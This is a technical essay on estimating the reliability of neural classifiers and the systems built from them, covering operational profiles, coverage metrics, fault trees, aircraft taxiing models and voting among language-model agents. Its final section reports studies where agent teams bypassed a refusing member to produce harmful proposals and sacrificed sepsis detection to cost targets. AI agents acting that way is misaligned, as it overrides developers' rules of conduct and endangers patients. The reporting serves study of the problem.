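I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the density of x under the operational profile. Nobody can evaluate this integral directly, so Dong and colleagues cut the input space into m small cells and replace it with a weighted sum:

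$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. The warehouse calculation has the same form, with two very large cells.

Each cell must be small enough that all inputs in it have the same true label. Dong and colleagues rely on other researchers' observation that, in real image collections, pictures of different things always lie some minimum distance apart. They estimate that distance from the data and make the cells smaller than that.

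They estimate the Opᵢ by kernel density estimation, which needs no labels. It places a small smooth hump on each data point and adds up the humps to form a surface. Multiplying the height of this surface at a cell's centre by the cell's volume gives the cell's share of use.

Dong and colleagues estimate λᵢ by drawing random inputs from the cell and counting how many the classifier gets wrong. They take the true label from labelled data in the cell. If there is none, they use the classifier's own majority answer within the cell instead. If the labels conflict, they set λᵢ to 1, the most pessimistic value.

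The classifier's outputs have to be compared with the true labels, because robustness alone is not evidence of reliability. A classifier that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust, since its output never changes, but it is wrong about every picture that doesn't show a dog.

The estimates for the cells are uncertain, and Dong and colleagues carry that uncertainty into the total. Writing E for the mean of an estimate and V for its variance, they calculate

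$$V[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( E[\lambda_i]^2\,V[\text{Op}_i] + E[\text{Op}_i]^2\,V[\lambda_i] + V[\lambda_i]\,V[\text{Op}_i] \Big)$$

An upper confidence bound is then the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which is the square root of this variance.

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions. The most demanding is that the data set came from real use, because all the weights depend on it. Two others are that no cell contains two true labels and that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. The method needs more than better-than-random accuracy. With ten classes, a classifier that is right on 15% of a cell's inputs beats random guessing, but its most common answer in that cell can still be wrong.

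The variance formula also requires all the estimates to be independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. The shares of use must add up to one, so they cannot be independent. In the example below, the humps are also 50 times as wide as a cell, so neighbouring cells get their weights from almost the same data points. Errors in those weights then tend to go in the same direction. Ignoring this dependence can make the total look much more certain than it is.

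### A worked example on a square

The example comes from a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points on a square with sides of length 1, and a classifier assigns each point to one of two classes. Dong and colleagues count both kinds of error, although if the classes were red and green traffic lights, mistaking red for green would be the dangerous one. They estimated the minimum distance at 0.004013 and chose cells 0.004 wide, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

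They also ran the method on two other artificial data sets, one with sparse data and one with dense data:

| Data set | Cells | Error on test points | Average over cells, unweighted | Average over cells, weighted by use (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 250 × 250 | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Siemens | 250 × 250 | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 |
| Dense | 500 × 500 | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

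In the Siemens example, weighting raises the average over cells from 0.002982 to 0.004891. The boundary between the two classes runs near the middle of the square, where the data are densest and the classifier makes most of its errors.

The test error of 0.0180 is almost four times the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's robustness, since it gives correct answers throughout most cells. Robustness cannot fully explain the difference, because if the test points came from the operational profile, as the method assumes, their error rate is also a direct estimate of λ. A difference this large has to come from chance in the test set or from the method's approximations.

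Two of these approximations can lower the estimate. Wide humps smooth the profile and move weight away from the crowded area where errors occur. If the classifier is wrong throughout a cell without data, its wrong answer is taken as the true label, and the cell counts as free of errors. The table fits this explanation, since the test error is 9.7 times the weighted estimate with sparse data but only 1.5 times with dense data.

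The printed confidence bound is also inconsistent with the printed variance. For the Siemens example, Dong and colleagues give a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the mean. The square root of 0.000004 is 0.002, so the bound should be 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.002, or about 0.0088, almost twice the printed figure. Adding 1.96 times the variance instead gives the printed figure. The bounds for the other two data sets follow the same pattern, and *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), the first version of the work, has the same bounds. The column labelled as variance may instead contain standard deviations, in which case the printed bounds are right.

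### From the square to photographs

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 of them, so nobody can visit every cell. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the profile in a compressed space. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, and run the density estimation on those numbers, 8 or 16 per image. Each compressed point, turned back into an image, becomes the centre of a cell that contains all images whose pixels differ from it by no more than a fixed amount. They then test a random sample of k cells and take the weighted average:

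$$\lambda \approx \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

The weight wᵢ is the estimated density of use at cell i. The confidence bound now accounts only for the randomness in picking the k cells and treats errors in the weights and in the λᵢ as negligible.

Within a cell, misclassified images can be extremely rare, so the researchers estimate their share in stages. They first find how often random noise brings the network somewhat closer to an error, then start from those cases and find how often more noise brings it closer still. Multiplying the fractions from all the stages gives the estimated share. If one sample in ten passes each stage, six stages are enough to estimate a share of one in a million.

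Dong and colleagues tested networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. For each dataset, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack algorithm has altered to cause errors.

| Data and training | Error on test images | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
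| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For the first network, the estimate of 0.047% is 50 times lower than the test error of 2.35%. Dong and colleagues found that the unweighted average over cells was higher than the test error and that the weights were very uneven. The density estimate probably gives most of the weight to typical digits, which are easy to read. A user whose digits came from the same source as the test images would see about 2.35% of them misread, so 0.047% is not a believable failure rate for that user.

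On CIFAR-10, a different network looks better on test error than on the estimated λ. Adversarial training nearly doubles the test error but cuts the estimated λ by more than two thirds. Which network is more reliable depends on whether real inputs contain the noise that the cells represent, in which every pixel varies at random by up to a tenth of the brightness range. Ordinary training is the better choice for clean photographs.

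Dong and colleagues measure robustness as the share of the cell around an image that a network misclassifies. For one CIFAR-10 image, that share was 42% after ordinary training and an estimated 2 × 10⁻²² after adversarial training. They also tried DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and AI2, a program that tries to prove that no error exists within a given distance. DeepFool found errors at distances of 0.019 and 0.21 respectively, while AI2 could not prove either network safe within the cell's radius of 0.1. Engineers can multiply a share by a frequency of use, but they cannot do that with a distance or a failed proof, which helps explain the choice of measure. However, the 2 × 10⁻²² estimate applies only to uniform random noise, and a smear on the lens is a far more likely cause of error.

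Dong and colleagues also tested the method on robots. One was a wheeled ground vehicle that had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training cut its detector's average precision, a combined score for finding and correctly classifying objects, from 0.98 to about 0.81. For the one-way sign, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.52 on the test images. They conclude that such training can reduce reliability when it lowers accuracy too much. The other robot was a simulated underwater vehicle, for which they also built a fault tree. Its average precision fell less, from 0.92 to 0.85, and its estimated reliability improved.

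### Where the weights and labels come from

Training data rarely follow the operational profile. According to *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021), developers usually collect balanced data so that the classifier performs well in every category, even if they do not yet know how people will use it. The warehouse team might photograph as many people as pallets, although the vehicle meets far more pallets. A density fitted to such data describes how the developers chose to collect it.

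Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data with expert knowledge, adding simulated images, or estimating the profile from the stream of inputs during operation. The last option is practical because the profile needs no labels. For example, the vehicle's clock is enough to show how much of its work happens at night. Zhao, Huang and colleagues propose using the profile to find faults as well. They would search for adversarial examples among frequent inputs, retrain the classifier on them, reassess it, and repeat this until it is reliable enough. They presented this plan without experiments.

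Another line of work selects tests from operational data and has people label only those. DeepEST, the method in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), picks inputs that look likely to fail and corrects the estimate for that preference. In experiments with four networks and three data sets, its four variants gave accurate estimates and generally exposed many more errors than existing sampling methods. *DeepSample* (2024) covers a wider range of sampling methods for the same purpose and examines which of them give unbiased estimates. These methods estimate accuracy on inputs as they occur and do not cover the region around each one. This matters little if the operational data are recent and plentiful, because they already contain real noise.

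*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) deals with operational data that lack detail. It applies conservative Bayesian inference to a classifier with separate probabilities for false alarms and misses. This avoids having to estimate millions of small weights, but the calculation still assumes that the operational profile stays stable.

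Cells without data are a more serious problem, because most cells remain empty however long the system runs. With two classes, if the classifier is wrong on 90% of an empty cell, the wrong label wins the majority vote and is treated as correct, so the method records an error rate of 10%. If the classifier is wrong on the whole cell, the recorded rate is zero. In the warehouse, a detector that never recognises a person crouching in a certain corner would therefore have a recorded error rate of zero there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest having people label such regions. The methods that sample operational data avoid empty cells by counting only inputs that somebody has labelled, but they provide no evidence about situations that have not yet come up.

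The size and position of the cells also affect the result. Dong and colleagues varied the cell radius for CORONET, a decision tree that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients, and found that the estimated reliability fell as the radius grew. For a given radius, the estimate agreed with one from 100,000 plain random samples, which supports the sampling procedure but does not show which radius to use.

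The estimates also changed between the two versions of the work. The 2021 version placed the cells in the compressed space and gave 3.65% for MNIST and 23.4% for CIFAR-10. The journal version placed them in pixel space and gave 0.047% and 31.5%. The MNIST estimate fell by a factor of 77, so an assessor who had to show a failure rate below 1% would have rejected the MNIST classifier under the first version and accepted it under the second.

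The rule for choosing the radius does not solve the problem either, because it depends on the distance between the two closest examples with different labels. More data can shorten that distance but not lengthen it, and a single mislabelled image could shrink every cell. Dong and colleagues recommend updating the distance as labelled data arrive and redrawing the cells when it changes significantly.

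Later work has improved how errors are measured within a region more than how regions are chosen. *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification* (2024) uses an exact binomial test, rather than a normal approximation, to check whether the share of errors around an input is acceptably low. *TestifAI* (2026) replaces random pixel noise with named changes, such as rotation, at several levels of severity. This makes the regions easier to connect to real-world events, but the overall score is an unweighted average over the tests.

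A plain average of test results can be far from the accuracy in use. Suppose a detector is right on 99% of sharp images, 95% of slightly blurred ones and 60% of badly blurred ones. The average is 85%. But if 90% of the images in use are sharp, 9% slightly blurred and 1% badly blurred, the detector is right 98% of the time. The team could weight TestifAI's results in the same way if it knew how often each change occurs in use.

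### Why neuron coverage cannot supply the weights

Programmers of conventional software often judge a test suite by its coverage, such as the share of lines of code that the tests execute. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, because the same lines run whatever the input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The rationale is that a test suite that leaves many neurons inactive also leaves part of the network's behaviour untested.

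Neuron coverage depends heavily on the network and the threshold. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100%.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the largest test of whether higher coverage makes a better test suite, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They extended two attack algorithms to activate more neurons and generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, which classified digits or photographs or steered a car. They then checked how coverage was related to how often the attacks caused errors, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes.

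Neuron coverage had a strong positive correlation with causing errors in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative one in 33. For how natural the images looked, there was 1 strong positive result and 44 negative ones, and for how evenly the answers were spread, there were 3 and 21. The researchers stress that these are correlations and that neuron coverage may still have some use. But raising coverage tended to make the images less like those the network would receive in practice, and a team needs realistic images to estimate reliability.

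Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier successes came from the search for adversarial examples, not from the coverage it achieved. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), the same experiments found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural inputs the network misclassified. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks with high coverage are not necessarily robust. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication with nine networks and four data sets, found that quality does not rise steadily with coverage.

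Newer measures also have problems. Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how widely the outputs of neurons vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower it. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding two more with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had proposed skipping any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in the experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so a team cannot tell when it has tested enough.

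Even a coverage measure without these faults would not provide the weights Opᵢ, because they depend on how people use the system, and coverage depends only on the network and the test inputs. A detector tested on the same 3,000 scenes for two warehouses, one with 10% night work and one with 40%, has the same coverage for both, but its estimated miss rates are 0.2% and 0.58%. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) adds that high coverage may only mean that the test set has the same gaps as the training set. If neither contains a person crouching behind a pallet, the network may have no neurons that respond to one, and the omission will not show in the coverage figure.

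## How does a component's failure rate become a system's?

The warehouse detector misses about 0.58% of obstacles when the vehicle meets 40% of them at night. The vehicle may still avoid an obstacle the detector missed, because the radar may pick it up or the detector may find it in the next image, with enough room left to stop. The vehicle can also hit an obstacle that the detector did find, for instance because the code brakes too late. To calculate the vehicle's collision rate from the detector's miss rate, the team needs a model of how the parts work together and of the situations the vehicle meets.

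### When an error does harm

*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for automated driving, counts only hazardous errors in the safety argument, because some errors, such as overlooking a distant vehicle, may not endanger the car. Engineers can define hazardous errors by a pattern, such as missing an object within 20 metres.

Whether a miss leads to a crash also depends on the traffic. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, modelled this for cars following other cars on German motorways. (MTBF is the mean time between failures.) They consider only severe misses, those that could cause a crash with serious injuries. In their model, such a miss causes a crash if the car in front is braking, or if it is slower and less than five seconds away. The crash rate is then the miss rate multiplied by the share of driving time spent in such situations:

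$$\lambda_{\text{crash}} = \lambda_{\text{miss}} \times \sum_i p_i\, s_i$$

Here pᵢ is the share of time the car drives in speed range i, and sᵢ is the share of that time in which a miss would cause a crash. Oboril and colleagues took both from 150 hours of traffic filmed by drones. With three speed ranges, the sum is 0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115, or about 0.199, so about one severe miss in five would cause a crash.

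The formula works in both directions. If the car is allowed one severe crash per million hours, its perception system is allowed about five severe misses in the same time. In the other direction, Oboril and colleagues ran a published object detector on 1.4 hours of recordings and found severe misses in 17 frames, or about 12 per hour, which gives a crash every 25 minutes. They expected a poor result from a simple academic detector, but the result also depends on how misses are counted. The 17 frames belonged to three events, and counting events instead of frames gives a crash every 2.3 hours.

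The multiplication also assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. Heavy rain may both blind the sensors and make other drivers brake, in which case the formula gives a crash rate that is too low.

A good detector does not guarantee a safe vehicle either. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) separates the car's perception from its driving policy, the software that decides how to react. In one of its experiments, the policy fails at a rate of 0.001 when perception has failed and 0.00001 when perception has worked. If perception fails on one hazard in 1,000, the total failure rate is about 0.000011. Making perception perfect would lower that rate by only 9%, because most of the accidents come from hazards that the car detected correctly and on time.

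Two components that work separately can also fail when combined. Suppose the warehouse detector takes 0.3 seconds to report an obstacle, but a programmer wrote the braking code assuming it takes 0.1. Each part can pass its own tests, and the vehicle will still stop too late.

### Hazard analysis and fault trees

Engineers usually look for such problems before they calculate anything. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a group of specialists applies guide words such as "no value", "wrong value" and "too late" to each connection between the parts of a system. For every deviation that could happen, they record the causes, consequences and possible countermeasures.

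Dong and colleagues did this for the simulated underwater vehicle on which they also tried their cell-based reliability model. The vehicle inspects pipelines and cables, then docks by itself. One entry in their study concerns a wrong value passing from the object detector to the path-planning software. The cause is a misclassification, and the consequences include erratic navigation and a collision with the equipment. The countermeasures include acoustic guidance and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects. A countermeasure may create new safety requirements, so the specialists repeat the study until no new requirements appear.

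The next step is a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures lead to an unwanted outcome. The outcome, called the top event, stands at the top, and the failures of individual parts, called basic events, stand at the bottom. Logic gates connect them. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all its inputs fail, while an OR gate needs just one. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) gives the general rule for the probability U of the top event:

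$$U = \sum_{b \in C}\; \prod_{v} p_v^{\,b_v}(1-p_v)^{1-b_v}$$

Each b is a list that marks every basic event v as having happened (1) or not (0), C is the set of lists for which the top event occurs, and pᵥ is the probability of event v. Multiplying the probabilities requires the basic events to be independent. For two events, the rule gives p₁p₂ at an AND gate and 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) at an OR gate.

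Suppose the warehouse vehicle fails to stop if its brakes fail, or if the camera and the radar both miss the obstacle. The brakes fail on 0.001% of demands and the radar on 1%. If the failures are independent, the camera and radar both miss the obstacle on 0.58% × 1%, or about 0.006%, of demands. Adding the brake failures gives a system failure rate of about 0.007%.

The team can also work backwards from a target for the whole system. Suppose the vehicle is allowed to fail to stop on at most 0.01% of demands. Brake failures account for 0.001%, which leaves 0.009% for missed obstacles. If the radar misses 1% of obstacles, the camera can miss up to 0.9%, so the detector's 0.58% would be good enough.

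Dong and colleagues planned to use their tree in both directions, but the printed version, whose top event is the loss of a safe distance, omits several branches and contains no probabilities. They wanted to derive the tolerable risk from the record of human divers and remote operators, but they lacked the data. They estimated how often the vehicle misclassifies objects, but not its errors in locating them, detecting them promptly or tracking them.

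Even a complete tree could not use their estimate directly, because it is a failure rate per image. A vehicle approaching a cable takes many images, and one wrong answer among them may have no effect. Suppose the vehicle comes too close only if it misclassifies ten images in a row, and each is wrong with probability 1%. The probability of coming too close is then 10⁻²⁰ if the errors are independent, but 1% if an error always lasts for the whole approach. The tree needs the probability of the whole run of errors, which cannot be calculated from the rate per image alone.

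### When the camera and the radar fail together

The warehouse result of 0.006% assumes that the radar works as well on the obstacles the camera misses as on all others. But a forklift might knock the bracket that holds both sensors, so that both point the wrong way. Engineers account for this in a fault tree by adding the shared cause as its own basic event.

Let c be the probability that a shared cause disables both sensors on a given demand, and p₁ and p₂ the total failure probabilities of the camera and the radar. If the remaining failures are independent, the probability that both fail is

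$$P(\text{both}) = c + \frac{(p_1-c)(p_2-c)}{1-c}$$

If a tenth of the camera's failures are shared, c is 0.058%. The second term is about 0.52% × 0.94%, or 0.005%, so the total is about 0.063%. That is eleven times the result for independent failures, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine tenths of the total. Improving the radar would hardly help, because the 0.058% from shared failures would remain even if the radar had no failures of its own.

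The camera's requirement changes as much as the result does. If a tenth of its failures are shared, the camera may miss only about 0.08% of obstacles for the vehicle to stay within its 0.01% limit. The detector's measured miss rate, though unchanged, would then be seven times what its requirement allows.

Failures can also coincide without any shared fault, if the same conditions are difficult for both sensors. The camera misses 0.074% of obstacles by day and 1.33% at night. Suppose the radar misses 0.33% by day and 2% at night, perhaps because metal cages fill the aisles at night and reflect its signal. Its average miss rate is still 1%. Even if the two sensors fail independently within each condition, together they miss 0.6 × 0.074% × 0.33% + 0.4 × 1.33% × 2%, or about 0.011%. Multiplying the averages gives about half of that.

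To measure how often both sensors miss the same obstacle, the team has to record them on the same scenes and check how the radar did where the camera failed. If the radar detected the obstacle in all six scenes where the camera missed it, the 95% upper confidence bound on the radar's miss rate in such scenes is still 39%. Even if the camera's miss rate is exactly 0.58%, the two together could then miss up to 0.23% of obstacles. With 59 camera misses, all caught by the radar, the bound on the radar's miss rate falls below 5% and the bound on the joint rate below 0.03%. Collecting 59 misses at the camera's rate takes about 10,000 scenes. Testing the two sensors together without knowing the camera's rate would also take about 10,000 scenes, with no joint misses, to support the same claim. The component figures therefore reduce the testing needed here only if the team already has recordings of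 both sensors from scenes where the camera failed.

If the vehicle brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, redundancy also adds unnecessary braking, because the vehicle responds to the false alarms of both. With a camera that gives false alarms on 1% of clear stretches and a radar that gives them on 2%, the vehicle would stop unnecessarily on about 3%.

### An aircraft that follows a line

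A standard fault tree does not represent time. It suits a vehicle that either stops or does not, but is less suited to a machine that steers continuously, because each error changes the situation in which the next one occurs. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, studied an unmanned aircraft that taxis along the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its nose and the runway's direction. An ordinary controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft should stay within 2 metres of the line.

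The same researchers had first studied the network alone. In their 2019 paper, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, they estimated how large its errors were likely to be for a given image, but did not determine how those errors relate to the aircraft's position. They later pointed out that the aircraft can leave the 2-metre band even if the network is accurate.

To model the whole aircraft, Asaadi and colleagues used a dynamic Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which each one has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables pointing to it. A dynamic one repeats the diagram for each time step and links each step to the next. Theirs has these variables:

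| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| True distance from the centreline | 9 intervals, 7 of them within 2 metres |
| Distance estimated by the neural network | 6 intervals |
| Direction estimated by the neural network | 3 intervals |
| Warning that the image is unlike the training data | yes or no |
| Camera image | pixel values |

The model cannot observe the true distance, so it calculates a probability for each of the nine intervals. Write aₜ for the true distance at step t, and e and h for the estimated distance and direction. The prediction for the next step, before a new image arrives, is

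$$P(a_t) = \sum_{a_{t-1}} P(a_t \mid a_{t-1},\, e_{t-1},\, h_{t-1})\; P(a_{t-1})$$

The first factor describes how the aircraft moves when the controller acts on those estimates. A new image then changes the probabilities, unless the warning indicates that the image is unreliable. The measure of assurance is the sum of the probabilities of the seven intervals within 2 metres. The model predicts six steps ahead, or about two seconds, which Asaadi and colleagues chose because the aircraft takes about that long to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit.

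All the data came from a commercial flight simulator. The researchers recorded about 37,000 images in clear and overcast weather at different times of day, along with the aircraft's true position. They used these data to fill in the table for the aircraft's movement and to train 280 decision trees that estimate its position from an image.

In one test scenario, the model gave about 95% confidence that the aircraft was within 2 metres of the line. This figure applies to a single moment, not a whole taxi run. The researchers and their industrial partners decided that the claim no longer holds once the model gives a probability of at least 30% that the aircraft is outside the limit. They chose this threshold to balance the risk of leaving the runway against the risk of stopping too often.

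They then compared the model with the neural network's own estimate, in conditions that neither had met during development. The table shows how often each was right about whether the aircraft was inside or outside the limit:

| Network trained in | Tested in | Inside: neural network | Inside: Bayesian model | Outside: neural network | Outside: Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
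| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 83% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 87% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 100% | 80% | 1% | 99% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 100% | 98% | 20% | 80% |

In the overcast test at 12:15, the neural network's estimate revealed only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was outside the limit, while the Bayesian model detected 99%. However, the Bayesian model also gave a false warning in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was inside the limit. Part of the improvement in detection may come from redundancy, since the decision trees are in effect a second way of analyzing each image. But they use the same image as the neural network, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both.

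The choice of intervals causes a further problem. According to Asaadi and colleagues, the model spreads its probability evenly across the intervals when its input is unlike its training data. With nine intervals, an even spread puts seven ninths inside the limit and two ninths, or 22%, outside. This is below the 30% threshold, so the rule would allow taxiing to continue even when the model provides no information about the aircraft's position.

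The results also depend on the simulator, which supplied the data for both the model and the tests. If real tyres grip a wet runway differently, the table for the aircraft's movement is wrong, and a test in the same simulator will not reveal the error. Asaadi and colleagues note that they had trouble getting enough useful data, and that data quality affects how well such a model represents the aircraft across its intended use.

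Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated a failure probability for a similar Boeing system, TaxiNet, directly from test counts. They ran the network on 11,108 images and counted how often it mistook one position or direction for another. When the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network was right in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5%. The shares of right and wrong estimates became the probabilities in a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. In each step, the network estimates the state, the controller sets the next move and the aircraft changes position. A program then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the line or points more than 35 degrees away from it.

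In this model, an aircraft that starts on the line and points straight ahead should keep going straight, but wrong estimates make it turn on its first move in 39% of cases. It turns right in 27% of cases. After a right turn, it has a 3.7% probability of turning right again, which takes it past 35 degrees. Two left turns in a row are extremely unlikely. The probability of exceeding 35 degrees within two moves is therefore about 1%, even though 39% of first moves are wrong. The controller usually corrects an error with its next move, but the risk adds up over a longer run.

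The model assumes that the errors in successive images are independent, given the aircraft's position. If glare from a wet runway misleads the network several times in a row, 3.7% is too low. The same problem affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added. It rejects images the network is likely to get wrong and takes new ones, stopping the aircraft after a set number of rejections. It rejects 17.9% of images, so with a limit of three the model gives a probability of only 0.6% that the aircraft has to stop at a given step, but in fog the safeguard might reject every image.

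### A vote among three language models

Software teams also combine language models, often hoping that they will catch each other's mistakes. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this on a set of agents, language-model programs that each carry out part of a task. One agent finds a chemical's page at the European Chemicals Agency, another saves the page as images, and a third reads the hazard statements from the images. They replaced the third agent with three, built on different models, and a voter that keeps each statement reported by at least two of them. An answer counts as correct only if it contains exactly the statements in the agency's record.

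They gave each agent nine substances, ten times each. On the seven substances with two or more hazard statements, the results were:

| Agent | Failures | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.0003 to 0.0260 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 0.1021 to 0.1291 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 0.4234 to 0.4369 |

The estimates come from a hierarchical statistical model, and the ranges show how much they depend on its prior. If the agents have failure probabilities a, b and c and fail independently, the probability that at least two fail is

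$$\Phi = ab + ac + bc - 2abc$$

The lower ends of the three ranges give 0.0434, and the upper ends give 0.0682. The voter can also fail, and the researchers assumed that it does so once in 1,000 demands. The system fails if the voter fails, or if the voter works and at least two agents fail:

$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.0434 = 0.0443 \qquad\qquad 0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.0682 = 0.0691$$

The system's failure probability on these substances is therefore between 4.4% and 6.9%, worse than the best agent's range of 0.03% to 2.6%. At the lower end, almost all of the 4.4% comes from the two weaker agents failing together and outvoting the best one. When the other two agents are this weak, a vote improves on the best agent only if that agent fails on more than about 8% of demands. By contrast, if three agents each failed independently on 10% of demands, the vote would fail on only 2.8%.

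The actual votes had one failure in 70, fewer than calculated, but GPT-5-mini alone had none. Voting protected against the worst agent, but it was not clearly more reliable than the best one. When the researchers used the actual votes to estimate the failure probability over all nine substances, the range overlapped with the best agent's.

The calculation was too pessimistic because the weaker agents never failed on the same run, whereas about three such runs would be expected if their failures were independent. But all of Gemini's failures were on one substance, and all of Qwen's were on three others. If these substances were chosen at random from the seven for each agent, the chance of no overlap would be 4/7, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence of how the agents would do on other chemicals.

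If every Gemini failure coincided with a Qwen failure, the system would fail on at least 10% of demands. Tunctürk and colleagues examined common causes, but they calculated shared failures as a fraction of the best agent's failure rate and applied them to all three agents. Because the best agent rarely fails, even the largest fraction barely changed the result. Their calculation leaves out causes that affect only the two weaker agents, although these matter most for this vote.

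The single failed vote involved an unavailable agent, which the reliability model doesn't account for. A server error had removed Gemini's answer on acetone, so the voter needed both remaining agents to agree. Qwen omitted a statement, so the vote lost it. With only GPT-5-mini and Qwen, the system fails on about 42% of demands if one mistake is enough to cause a failure. Gemini was unavailable in one of the 70 runs. Including this in the calculation raises the lower end of the estimated system failure rate from 4.4% to about 5.0%, a bigger change than the voter term makes.

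The 267 usable answers about nine substances are also far weaker evidence than 267 independent tests. When the researchers counted each substance only once, the range for the voting system over all nine widened to between 5% and 41%, and the range for the best agent to between 0.4% and 34%. That evidence doesn't show which design is better. All three agents also receive the same saved page, so voting cannot correct an earlier error, such as finding the page for the wrong chemical.

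### Teams that behave differently from their members

Fault trees and voting formulas assume that a component's measured failure rate stays the same inside the system. This is reasonable for a radar, which does not become less reliable when a camera is installed next to it. But language-model agents receive instructions and messages from one another that can change their behavior, so an agent's failure rate in the system may differ from the rate measured on it alone.

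Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. The teams achieved more of the business goals but followed the developer's published rules of conduct less closely. In the consulting tasks, single agents sometimes refused a harmful request. When an agent in a team refused, the others stopped writing to it and carried on, so the refusal didn't prevent the harmful proposal. Refusals explain only about a fifth of the difference in conduct. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.9 points higher than teams on a seven-point scale for conduct, and 2.3 points higher with all refusals excluded.

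In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared the share of cases caught by a single agent's program with the share caught by a program from a team of one manager and eight programmers.

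With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither the single-agent result nor the gap on the other task predicted the team's result. These gaps show how agents choose between conflicting goals, and may be smaller on tasks where safety doesn't conflict with other goals.

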